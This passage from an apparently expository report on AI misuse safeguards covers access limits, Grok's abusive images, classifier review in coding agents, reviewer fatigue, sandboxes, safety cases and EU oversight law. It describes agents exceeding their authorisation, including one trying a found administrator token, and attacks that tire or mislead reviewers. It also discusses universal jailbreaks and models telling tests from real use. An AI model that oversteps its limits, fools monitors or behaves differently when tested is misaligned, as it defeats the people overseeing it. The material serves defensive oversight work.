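Bans come later still, because someone must first recognise the misuse. They also work only if the user finds it hard to return, which Van Rootselaar did not. A developer can also tighten safeguards without banning anyone. OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and uses more context when monitoring them. This could protect against a user who sends many harmless-looking requests, but it burdens anyone whose account OpenAI has wrongly classed as higher risk.

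### Do access limits matter most for severe harms?

Some people argue that access limits and withheld capabilities matter most for severe harms because they work without harmful requests having to be recognised. The argument is strong when a single success could be catastrophic, because someone who keeps trying can get past a good filter but cannot gain access to a model just by persisting.

Suppose a model has a million users, of whom 20 want to use it for a serious attack. Each harmful request has an independent 0.5% chance of getting past both the model's refusals and a classifier, and nobody bans the attackers. If each attacker tries 500 times, each has about a 92% chance of getting at least one request through, so about 18 of them will succeed. If the developer instead gives the model only to 10,000 vetted users, and the vetting keeps out 19 of the 20 attackers, at most one can succeed.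 But 990,000 people, nearly all of them harmless, lose access to the model.

The argument applies fully only when users cannot access the capability at all, such as when the model is unreleased or its training never included the knowledge. It applies less well to Fable 5, whose classifiers still have to recognise a topic. Verifying users requires recognising dangerous people rather than dangerous requests, which may be no easier if the person works for a respectable laboratory.

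### Objections from the people who lose access

Researchers bear much of the burden of safeguards. Even after Anthropic relaxed its biology blocks in August 2026, it said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Its support programme for scientists limits biology and chemistry researchers to Opus-class models while Anthropic sets up an access programme with the US government. To qualify for support, applicants must lead research at an academic or nonprofit institution, although they can then add members of their laboratory. Rules like these are easy to check, but they favour people with established positions over independent researchers who may be just as trustworthy.

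Averages can hide how much legitimate work a safeguard blocks. Anthropic reported at launch that under 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback, in which Opus 4.8 answers a request that Fable 5 refuses. That could mean that every user meets a fallback in one session in 20, or that one user in 20 meets one in every session. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* suggests that the burden was very uneven. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, saw fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, mostly on science questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI recorded 93% accuracy when Opus 4.8 answered the requests that Fable 5 refused, but 56% when each refusal counted as a wrong answer. API customers got an outright refusal unless they had switched the fallback on.

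Anthropic also introduced a rule with Fable 5's safeguards that it would keep all traffic for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on the model because it did not want to hand over its private questions. A buyer that handles confidential data may likewise have to choose between letting Anthropic keep that data for 30 days and not using the model for it.

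A third objection is that attackers can use an equivalent open model. This is a reasonable objection to broad restrictions on routine work, since Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model, was among those that found the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. The objection is much weaker for abilities that other models lack. Mythos 5's lead on exploit development suggests that an attacker could not have got the same help from Opus 4.8. Withholding such an ability delays attackers until an open model catches up. Developers should therefore compare a restricted capability with what is freely available, and relax the restriction when it no longer keeps anything important from attackers.

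### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, people on the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in real photographs. Grok's public account complied and posted the results. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that the account posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. A 14-fold rise is easy to detect without judging any images, so an automatic limit on volume could have slowed the abuse while staff investigated.

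The Times estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The estimate used one AI model to detect women in 525,000 of the images and another to classify whether the images were sexual, and people then checked a selection. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, classed 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, which implies about three million in total. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53% of more than 20,000 images.

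Sampling error cannot explain the gap between 41% and 65%, because a random sample of 20,000 has a margin of error of less than one percentage point. CCDH counted men and children as well as women, and included anyone in underwear or swimwear. Its estimate that Grok made about 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise. It rests on 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000. None of these counts shows how many of the people depicted had consented.

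X first responded by acting against users. On 4 January it promised action against illegal content, which a spokesperson quoted by TechSpot said included removing material and permanently suspending accounts. This did not work quickly. In *Grok’d*, the Centre for Information Resilience reports that on 9 January its staff needed only 15 minutes to find two methods that people were using to make child sexual abuse material with Grok. South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X on 15 January.

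On 8 January, X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users. According to Conger and colleagues, this significantly reduced the number of images. It also made users easier to trace, and CIR argues that someone who has to give billing details will find it harder to return after a ban. But Futurism notes that paying users could still have Grok undress people in images. The Grok website stayed open to everyone, and CIR found it required neither a login nor proof of age.

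The third restriction covered the content itself. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) describes X's 14 January announcement as a set of measures to stop Grok undressing real people in images. Grok's public account then largely ignored requests for bikinis, although it still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The block did not extend to Grok's app or website.

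Nine Reuters reporters tested what Grok would still produce, using clothed photographs of themselves and one another. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. The fall from 82% to 67% is small enough that it could be chance. The reporters stated in many of the prompts that the person was vulnerable or had not agreed, so innocent-looking requests do not explain Grok's failures. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical prompts every time. However, the flood of sexualised images on Grok's public account had stopped, so the content block probably worked where X applied it.

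The problem persisted into June. WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) reviewed hundreds of public Grok links and found that dozens led to sexualised images or videos, some made without the subject's consent. The pages did not show when users had created them, so the findings cannot establish how often Grok was still complying with such requests.

CIR also suggests blocking common phrases, since more than half of the 1,625 abusive requests it collected used similar or repeated wording. But it found those requests through keyword searches, so its sample probably overstates how repetitive abusive requests were. A phrase filter would have been a fast partial remedy, while a classifier that checks the finished image could also catch abusive images requested in unfamiliar wording.

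### Matching safeguards to harms

Withholding a capability makes little sense for self-harm, because a person in distress needs a good answer from the model, and a ban may cut off a conversation that was helping. Clear instructions to the model and checks of the whole conversation have better evidence behind them. Fraud is difficult because a fraudulent email can look just like a real one from a bank, so a strict classifier would stop many honest messages. Limits on volume and checks on accounts are more promising, but the evidence for them comes from other kinds of abuse.

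| Harm | Safeguards with the best evidence | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous knowledge | Withheld models or verified access; classifiers with a weaker fallback model; filtered training data for open-weight models | Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests; filtering resisted 10,000 steps of retraining | Legitimate researchers lose access, and other models may catch up |
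| Abusive images | Refusals and image checks on every route to the model, backed by traceable accounts | Three rival chatbots refused all of Reuters' prompts; X's content block helped on the public account | One unprotected app or website is enough |
| Self-harm | Safety instructions in the system prompt; monitoring across the whole conversation | Fable 5.1 handled 94% of long test conversations properly with claude.ai's instructions and 60% without | Simulated users may not behave like people in distress |
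| Fraud | Volume limits, account checks and bans | Indirect: X's paywall reduced the number of images | Criminals can spread the work over many accounts |

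## Choosing safeguards when human review is weak

A seeded test can show that reviewers miss most of the harmful outputs they review, but the remedy depends on why they miss them. Reviewers may have too many cases, too little information about each one, too little time, or no authority to stop anything, and telling them to concentrate harder doesn't fix any of these problems.

| Problem | Typical sign | First remedy to try |
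|---|---|---|
| Too many cases | Reviewers catch less as a session goes on | Send them fewer routine cases |
| Too little information | They catch more when the prompt states the consequences | Show what the action would do |
| Too little time | Actions go ahead before anyone could have read them | Make actions wait, and refuse them if nobody answers |
| No authority | Reviewers recognise harm that nobody then stops | Let reviewers stop the system themselves |

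Better information can make review faster without making it more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new display that showed a web-browsing agent's assumptions and the requirements of its task. The 12 participants found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few to rule out a useful gain in accuracy. Still, an organisation that improves its prompts should repeat the seeded test, because reviewers may like a display that doesn't help them.

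Refusal is the safest default when time is short. When Claude Code runs unattended, Anthropic has it deny any action that needs approval unless someone has arranged approval in advance, so some jobs will fail overnight.

When reviewers lack authority, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving them the power to stop an agent, pause its work, revoke its access to tools and roll back pending actions. This is advice rather than a trial result, but an organisation can check its own arrangements by asking a reviewer to stop a harmless test agent and timing how long it takes.

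### How many cases to send to a person

Many systems score each action for risk and send it to a human reviewer if the score passes a threshold. A low threshold sends the reviewer more of the harmful actions, but also many harmless ones that use up attention. Turan (2026) simulated this trade-off in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using 125 possible actions by a coding agent.

The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until reaching a capacity of *C* cases. After that, the chance of catching a harmful action falls by 2 percentage points with each case, to a minimum of 20%. For case number *n*, once *n* is above *C*, it is:

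*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (*n* − *C*))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 therefore has a 60% chance of catching a harmful action at case 45. Turan tested different thresholds to measure how much harm got through, either because the system didn't send the action for review or because the reviewer was too tired to catch it.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Harmful actions let through at that share | Let through if the system escalates everything |
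|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating every action was always worse than escalating about two thirds of them. But two thirds is a poor target for ordinary work, because 83 of the 125 test actions needed approval or blocking. Where nearly all actions are harmless, the best share to escalate is probably much lower.

Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones to tire the reviewer. When the system escalated 88% of routine actions, adding 50 harmless ones gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it escalated 26%, the reviewer caught the malicious action every time until the attacker had added about 100. With about 250, the attack succeeded 80% of the time, which was also its highest success rate against the first system. The higher threshold therefore delays a patient attacker but does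 not stop one. The malicious action always reached the reviewer in these simulations, so the comparison omits the risk that a higher threshold would let it through without review.

Turan's simulation had no human participants, so it shows what would happen if reviewers tired in the way Turan assumed. In the formula, fresh reviewers make no mistakes, and breaks don't restore their vigilance. Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so real reviewers may have much less vigilance to lose. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) provides some support for targeted escalation, citing a 2025 finding that it raised the catch rate by about 15% over blanket oversight, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

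People who see fewer prompts do not necessarily read them more carefully. In Yan's study, one group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for people who were asked about every action, but they blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed those decisions, and they approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. The groups differed in more than the number of prompts, so the prompts may not explain the gap.

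### Automated first review in Claude Code

A classifier can handle routine approvals and leave a few for people. In Claude Code's auto mode, file reads and most edits inside the project folder go ahead without review. A classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands, unless a fixed rule has already decided them.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the actions the agent proposes. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve something. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, which may contain hostile instructions. These removals also take away useful context. For example, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks a job number from a list, the classifier cannot check whose job it is.

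Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier with two stages. A quick filter errs towards blocking, and a slower check then reconsiders whatever the filter flagged. In the original version, the second stage cut the false alarm rate on real traffic from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the miss rate on real cases of an agent overstepping from 6.6% to 17%. There were only 52 such cases, so the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

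When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If an unattended run has nobody to ask, the action stays blocked and the agent carries on with other work.

In auto mode, Anthropic lets users lift some blocks but not others. A request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but a request to force-push a particular branch does. Sending private code or passwords to an outside destination stays prohibited even if the user asks for it. To do that, the user would have to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

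An organisation can add its own prohibitions, but the classifier still has to recognise when one applies. Anthropic recommends a separate deny rule for an action that must never run. The software enforces this rule before the classifier is involved.

### Evidence on automated review

The 1,053-tester experiment strongly favoured the classifier, but it used clearly dangerous commands in an artificial setting. Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

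These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what else the systems flagged. Suppose manual and auto mode each had 100,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful. If the systems flagged all 63 in each mode, plus 937 other sessions in manual mode and 2,562 in auto mode, the harmful shares would be 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for auto, even though both modes were equally dangerous.

Users also chose their own mode, and people who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. All the sessions came from accounts whose holders had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and the announcement does not say how many there were. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it is much weaker evidence than the experiment.

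Apollo Research provided an outside test by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the method, while the results come from Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across both the attacks Apollo had shared with Anthropic and those it had kept back. Among the attacks Apollo kept back, the new version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. If the miss rate on these attacks also started at 12%, it would have fallen to just under 8%, so the improvement was not limited to attacks Anthropic had seen. But all the attacks were deliberately malicious, and an agent's honest mistakes may be easier or harder to catch.

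Automated review did far worse when an action broke an unstated limit. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents deliberately vague tasks, such as a request to delete old files that didn't say whose. The automated reviewers approved 13 of 24 actions that went too far in Claude Code, 28 of 35 in Qwen Code and 78 of 84 in Codex. Switching to a stronger model did not reliably help. Of these 143 actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up.

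When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating what the agent could change, the reviewers' miss rates on the same actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and they also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with that sentence in the request, none proposed an action beyond what was allowed. Writing a clearer request is also easier than adding a reviewer, but users who forget a restriction will benefit less, because the added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key.

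### When a person should still decide

A good reason to keep people involved in high-stakes changes is that they know what they meant, even if they never wrote it down. For example, someone who asks for a clean-up knows whose files they meant. Anthropic still recommends reviewing high-stakes changes personally, and says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action.

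The poor results for human approval come mostly from people answering routine prompts. An engineer who gets one important request a day, with a plain description of its effects and time to investigate, may do much better. The existing results do not show whether this is so, and an organisation should test it with planted requests before relying on it. Approval from an engineer who knows nothing about the affected system adds little protection.

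### Safeguards that need no vigilance

Narrow permissions limit the damage even if everyone approves the wrong action. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a version of Claude Code in which the agent cannot access the credentials for a code repository. A separate program holds them and checks that the agent changes only the permitted branch.

Restricting the agent's own login is not enough if it can find other credentials. In a test in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), an agent tried a destructive operation with every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file. A fixed gate blocked all seven attempts. The study was small and its formal tests were inconclusive, but the case shows why a limit should not depend on the agent's cooperation.

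Written instructions to an agent are much weaker than rules that software enforces. In 56 of the 290 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues studied, the agent had not followed its instructions. Sometimes it ignored them, and sometimes the software had dropped them while shortening a long conversation. Fixed rules also tend to fail on different cases from AI judges, so they are a useful addition to a classifier. A rule that protects the file itself covers more than a rule that blocks one delete command, because an agent can delete the same file with another program.

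A sandbox confines an agent to certain files and network addresses, so it can work there without asking permission. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. The sandbox has to restrict both files and the network, because an agent that can read a secret and reach any website can leak it. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed agent can still leak data through any network access it has, or damage project files it is allowed to change. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated requests to step outside an overly strict sandbox push users to switch it off.

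*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) shows how few agent actions may reach a person at OpenAI. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by Codex, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. A separate AI reviewer checked the other 720 and rejected seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of those, and the remaining three reached a person. These numbers measure how often people were interrupted, not how safe the actions were. In separate tests with synthetic cases, the reviewer stopped about 90% of actions that overstepped the user's wishes, and OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it.

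Making actions reversible also helps when nobody spots the danger beforehand. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users recovered from the damage, 40% involved some permanent loss. To prevent such losses, their file system keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the user could still review the changes before they affected the real files.

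*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs each command in an isolated environment before deciding whether to approve it. Reading a command may not reveal what it will do, because the same clean-up command might delete only temporary files in one project but all the source code in another. The system gives an AI reviewer a summary of what the command did, then keeps the changes or rolls them back. Harm occurred in 6.7% of 682 tasks, compared with at least 14.8% for six existing systems. When the danger was hidden inside a tool that the command ran, the figures were 7.8% and at least 35.3%. The system blocked only 1% of matching harmless tasks. The reviewer was a model, so people may not gain as much from the same summary. Rolling back a command cannot recall an email or a leaked password, so Wu and colleagues cut off outside network access.

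A delay can make other actions reversible, for example by holding an email for ten minutes or keeping deleted records for a month. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, 83% of users whose awareness was known noticed the harm immediately and another 10% noticed later. This suggests even a short delay would often help, though people who never notice harm rarely report it. The delay has to last longer than the organisation takes to respond. OpenAI took almost three hours to stop the internal agent that had contacted an outside chatbot, so a one-hour delay would have ended too early.

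### Ways to make reviewers more alert

**Reviewing whole plans.** Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual prompts, which suggests that they read the plans. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in a command. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite a finding that involving users in planning does not lead them to trust an agent appropriately. Plan review is therefore best for catching a wrong goal, and something else has to check the individual steps. Claude Code users can switch to auto mode when they approve a plan, so they may not review anything after it.

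**Deciding before seeing the AI's answer.** A reviewer who has already written down an answer can compare it with the AI's. In the confirmation bias study by Recchia and colleagues, every participant answered alone first, so the results cannot show whether this helped. An engineer reviewing an agent's commands could note which records the task should affect before opening the agent's proposal.

Anthropic's testers performed worse as a session went on, which indirectly supports rotating reviewers in shorter shifts, but the experiment did not test rotation. Even if rotation had kept every tester as alert as at the start, they would still have missed five out of six dangerous commands.

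Adding **a second reviewer** would cut the share of harmful cases missed from 40% to 16% if each reviewer misses 40% and their errors are independent, or to about 23% if the correlation is 0.3. Two people as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would together still miss about 75%. These figures are calculations, not trial results, and they assume that neither reviewer relaxes because the other is there. The second reviewer should not see the first one's verdict. A prompt that hides the danger will still mislead both.

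**Continuous seeded tests** have direct experimental support from Becker and colleagues' study of planted targets, although that study used a simple visual task. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends planting known failures among approvals and reserving some decisions for people so that they keep their skills.

An organisation can test any of these measures by giving it to a random half of its reviewers and comparing how many planted items each half catches.

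### A team with 400 approvals a day

Suppose the software company's engineers answer 400 approval prompts a day, and 100 of the 10,000 prompts they answer in 25 working days are for dangerous commands. If the engineers stop 15% of the dangerous commands, as a seeded test suggests, the other 85 run. Reading every prompt for two minutes would take more than 13 hours a day, so the main problem is the number of prompts.

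The company moves routine work into a sandbox with snapshots and assumes this will remove 84% of permission prompts, as it did at Anthropic. Fixed rules block a few operations outright. An engineer must approve changes to live systems, and each request states the effects plainly and expires if nobody answers within a day. A classifier handles all other actions.

| Who or what decides | Commands | Dangerous commands | Dangerous commands that still do harm |
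|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the command runs in the sandbox | 8,400 | 50 | 5 |
| Fixed rules | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| An engineer | 250 | 20 | 8 |
| A classifier | 1,250 | 20 | 4 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 17 |

The table is based on three assumptions: the sandbox contains or reverses the damage from 45 of its 50 dangerous commands, engineers now catch 60%, and the classifier catches 80%. The engineers answer ten prompts a day instead of 400, and the number of harmful commands falls from 85 to 17.

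Most of that improvement would remain even if the engineers paid no closer attention. If they still caught only 15%, the total would rise to 26. If the sandbox contained only half of its dangerous commands, the total would be 37, so the company should test the sandbox first.

The smaller queue is also harder to measure. Planting one item in every 200 prompts would now produce about one result a month. The company could instead plant one in 20 and get 100 results in about eight months. The higher rate should distort the results less than it would have in the old queue, because 8% of the commands that reach an engineer are already dangerous.

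## Judging whether an organisation's safeguards are enough

The software company's new arrangement would let 17 dangerous commands do harm in 25 working days, down from 85. That is a large improvement, but whether it is enough depends on how many the company is prepared to accept.

### Setting the limit before the test

An organisation should choose that number before it sees any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick one that its system already meets. A simple limit is:

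limit = harmful outputs it will accept in a year / harmful requests it expects in a year

Suppose the heater retailer expects 200 customers a year to ask how to bypass a safety cut-off, and will accept one harmful answer every two years. Its limit on the failure rate is 0.5 / 200, or 0.25%. By the rule of three, it needs 1,200 independent tests without a failure to show that the chatbot meets this limit. The table shows what other test results would mean. Each end of the range is a limit at 95% confidence.

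| Failures in 1,200 tests | True failure rate could be | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up to 0.25% | Within the limit |
| 2 | 0.03% to 0.52% | Not shown either way |
| 10 | 0.45% to 1.4% | Over the limit |

Two failures in 1,200 is a rate of 0.17%, which looks like a pass, but the true rate could easily be twice the limit. The retailer should therefore run more tests, and decide in advance how many. If it keeps adding tests until the figure drops below the limit, a chatbot that fails too often may eventually pass by luck.

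The largest developers often make looser commitments than this. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and that it is unclear who makes the final decision. Several measure risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules. A buyer should ask for the limit as a number, the date the developer set it, and the name of the person who can stop a release.

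### The UK principles, step by step

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers who want to show that their safeguards prevent misuse. A deploying organisation can follow the same steps on a smaller scale.

1. **State the requirement.** The developer turns a rule for users into a rule for safeguards. "Customers may not use the chatbot to bypass a cut-off" becomes "the safeguards must prevent customers from doing so". The requirement should also say who might try, since a curious customer and a determined attacker call for different tests.
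2. **List the safeguards.** System safeguards stop someone who has access from getting harmful outputs, and access safeguards keep that person out altogether. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two working over time. The retailer would probably find that it has nothing in the last group.
3. **Gather evidence.** This can include attacks by experts, fixed sets of test requests and automated attacks. Outsiders should collect some of the evidence or check what the developer collected.
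4. **Plan regular reassessment.** New jailbreaks can weaken a safeguard that passed its first test.
5. **Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.** The developer writes down its justification, shows it to outside reviewers and, ideally, publishes a version with sensitive details removed.

The steps organise the evidence but do not set a threshold for deciding whether safeguards are enough. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective. It recommends judging each major way of offering a model separately, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. Separate judgements would have stopped anyone from applying a claude.ai result to a company using the API.

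### An example safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote one for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help people cause large-scale harm. The AI Security Institute, which worked on the safety case, says in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* that the aim was to connect test results to decisions about releasing a model.

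The assistant must not add more than a fixed amount, *T*, to expected annual harm. The argument covers novices who have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks on an attempt.

As safeguards, the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers on requests and answers, checks users' identities and bans repeat offenders. It also pays people who report jailbreaks, and it updates the model and classifiers every 24 hours to counter new ones.

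The developer tests its safeguards by hiring skilled attackers, called a red team, and paying them for getting harmful requests answered. The attackers must not own shares in the company, since that would give them a reason to fail. The result for each attacker is a curve showing how many requests they had got answered after a given number of hours.

Banning the attackers during the test would interrupt their search for jailbreaks, so the developer instead tells them when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score. A second team works out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

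**The estimated risk.** The developer then converts hours into harm. If *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* the damage from a successful one, the yearly risk is:

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *p*(*t*) is the chance that someone who spends time *t* succeeds, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The integral is therefore the average chance of success. The developer calculates *R* with the safeguarded assistant and again with no assistant, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds.

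Safeguards lower *p*(*t*) by using up the attacker's time. Suppose that 20 people a year each spend 100 days on an attempt, and each success does £100 million of damage. Without an assistant, each person has a 0.1% chance of success, so the expected damage is £2 million a year. An assistant without safeguards raises that chance to 0.2% after 40 days of use and 1% after 100. If getting past the safeguards takes 60 of the 100 days, the attacker has 40 days left to use the assistant, and the chance of success is 0.2%. The expected damage is then £4 million a year. The assistant adds £2 million of this, which is below a threshold *T* of £3 million, so it passes.

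If a universal jailbreak cut those 60 days to almost nothing, the assistant would add £18 million a year, six times the limit. The developer therefore keeps testing after release and promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month of seeing the risk rise towards the limit. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, because attempts take so long, so responding within a month was fast enough, at least with the numbers they chose.

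### Where the argument is weakest

Much of the argument depends on expert judgement. Experts vouch for the choice of test requests, the number of attackers and the risk model's assumptions, and the developer has no measurements to check these against. In the invented example, the assistant passes with 20 attempts a year but fails with more than 30, and nobody can count attempts precisely enough to distinguish the two. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is generally better than no model.

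The formula can also produce a negative result. If the safeguards took up 95 of the 100 days, the attacker might do worse than someone with no assistant, and the assistant would appear to make the world safer. This happens because the formula leaves out the attacker's option to give up on the assistant and work without it. A developer should therefore count a negative result as zero.

The argument also requires the model to behave in tests as it does in use, a claim that has become harder to defend since 2025. Part of the evidence for it is that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use. A safety case written today therefore needs direct evidence that the model behaves the same way in both.

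The only evidence for the developer's promise to respond within a month is its own written policy. Clymer and colleagues suggest practising with drills, and a timed drill would be much better evidence. Even if the developer reliably responded within a month, that would be too slow for harms that need only a few requests, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem.

Human review gets the least scrutiny. In the example, a person reviews the worst incidents and reports users to the authorities, but the developer never measures how often that person recognises a threat. This doesn't weaken the argument as long as the risk estimate doesn't assume that the reviews reduce risk. An organisation that does assume this has to add a seeded test of its reviewers.

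*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that safety cases for advanced AI need firmer foundations, drawn from established practice in other safety work, and attention throughout a system's life. For a buyer, this means a safety case needs an expiry date, because a new model, a changed system prompt or a newly published jailbreak can each invalidate part of the evidence.

### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard as a floor

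A full safety case is too much work for most buyers, who may only want to rule out badly protected models. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards serves that purpose. It requires that no known or easily discovered combination of common jailbreak methods can reliably make a model give practical help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or with cyberattacks. A model fails FAR.AI's tests if it has a universal jailbreak in any domain.

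FAR.AI based the Standard on defences that other developers already use, so a failure is hard to excuse. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in July 2026, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed. Testers also found no universal jailbreaks in the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so a developer can meet the Standard without its newest model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could make the Standard a condition of public contracts.

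A test that finds no successful jailbreaks is much weaker evidence than one that finds some, especially in biology. The automated judge that Timm and colleagues used missed about a third of the successful biology jailbreaks, compared with 11% in cyber.

The tests also ran most models at or near their highest reasoning settings, which generally makes them harder to jailbreak. The result may not hold for a buyer who chooses a lower setting to save money. The Standard does not measure over-refusal or human review, and it leaves out harms such as fraud and self-harm.

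### What the law requires of human oversight

The EU's AI Act regulates human review most directly, but only for high-risk systems. These include many systems used in hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, and AI used as a safety component in certain products. The heater retailer's chatbot and the software company's coding agent would probably not count as high-risk.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its outputs, override or ignore them, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

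Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review reported both dates in July 2026.

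Neither article sets a minimum catch rate. Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds they have defined beforehand, but the Act does not clearly extend this requirement to the people who oversee those systems. An organisation could therefore formally comply by appointing trained reviewers with a stop button, even if those reviewers miss most harmful outputs.

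Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as refusing a loan. A company cannot avoid the restriction just by having an employee click "approve". Under European regulators' guidance, human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts the phrase "meaningful human involvement" into law.

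A bank could test whether its staff are meaningfully involved in decisions by planting applications with an obvious error in the score and counting how many the staff correct. This would be better evidence than the share of recommendations they overturn, which cannot prove meaningful involvement, just as a software team's approval rate cannot prove careful review.

### The criticism that people cannot do the job

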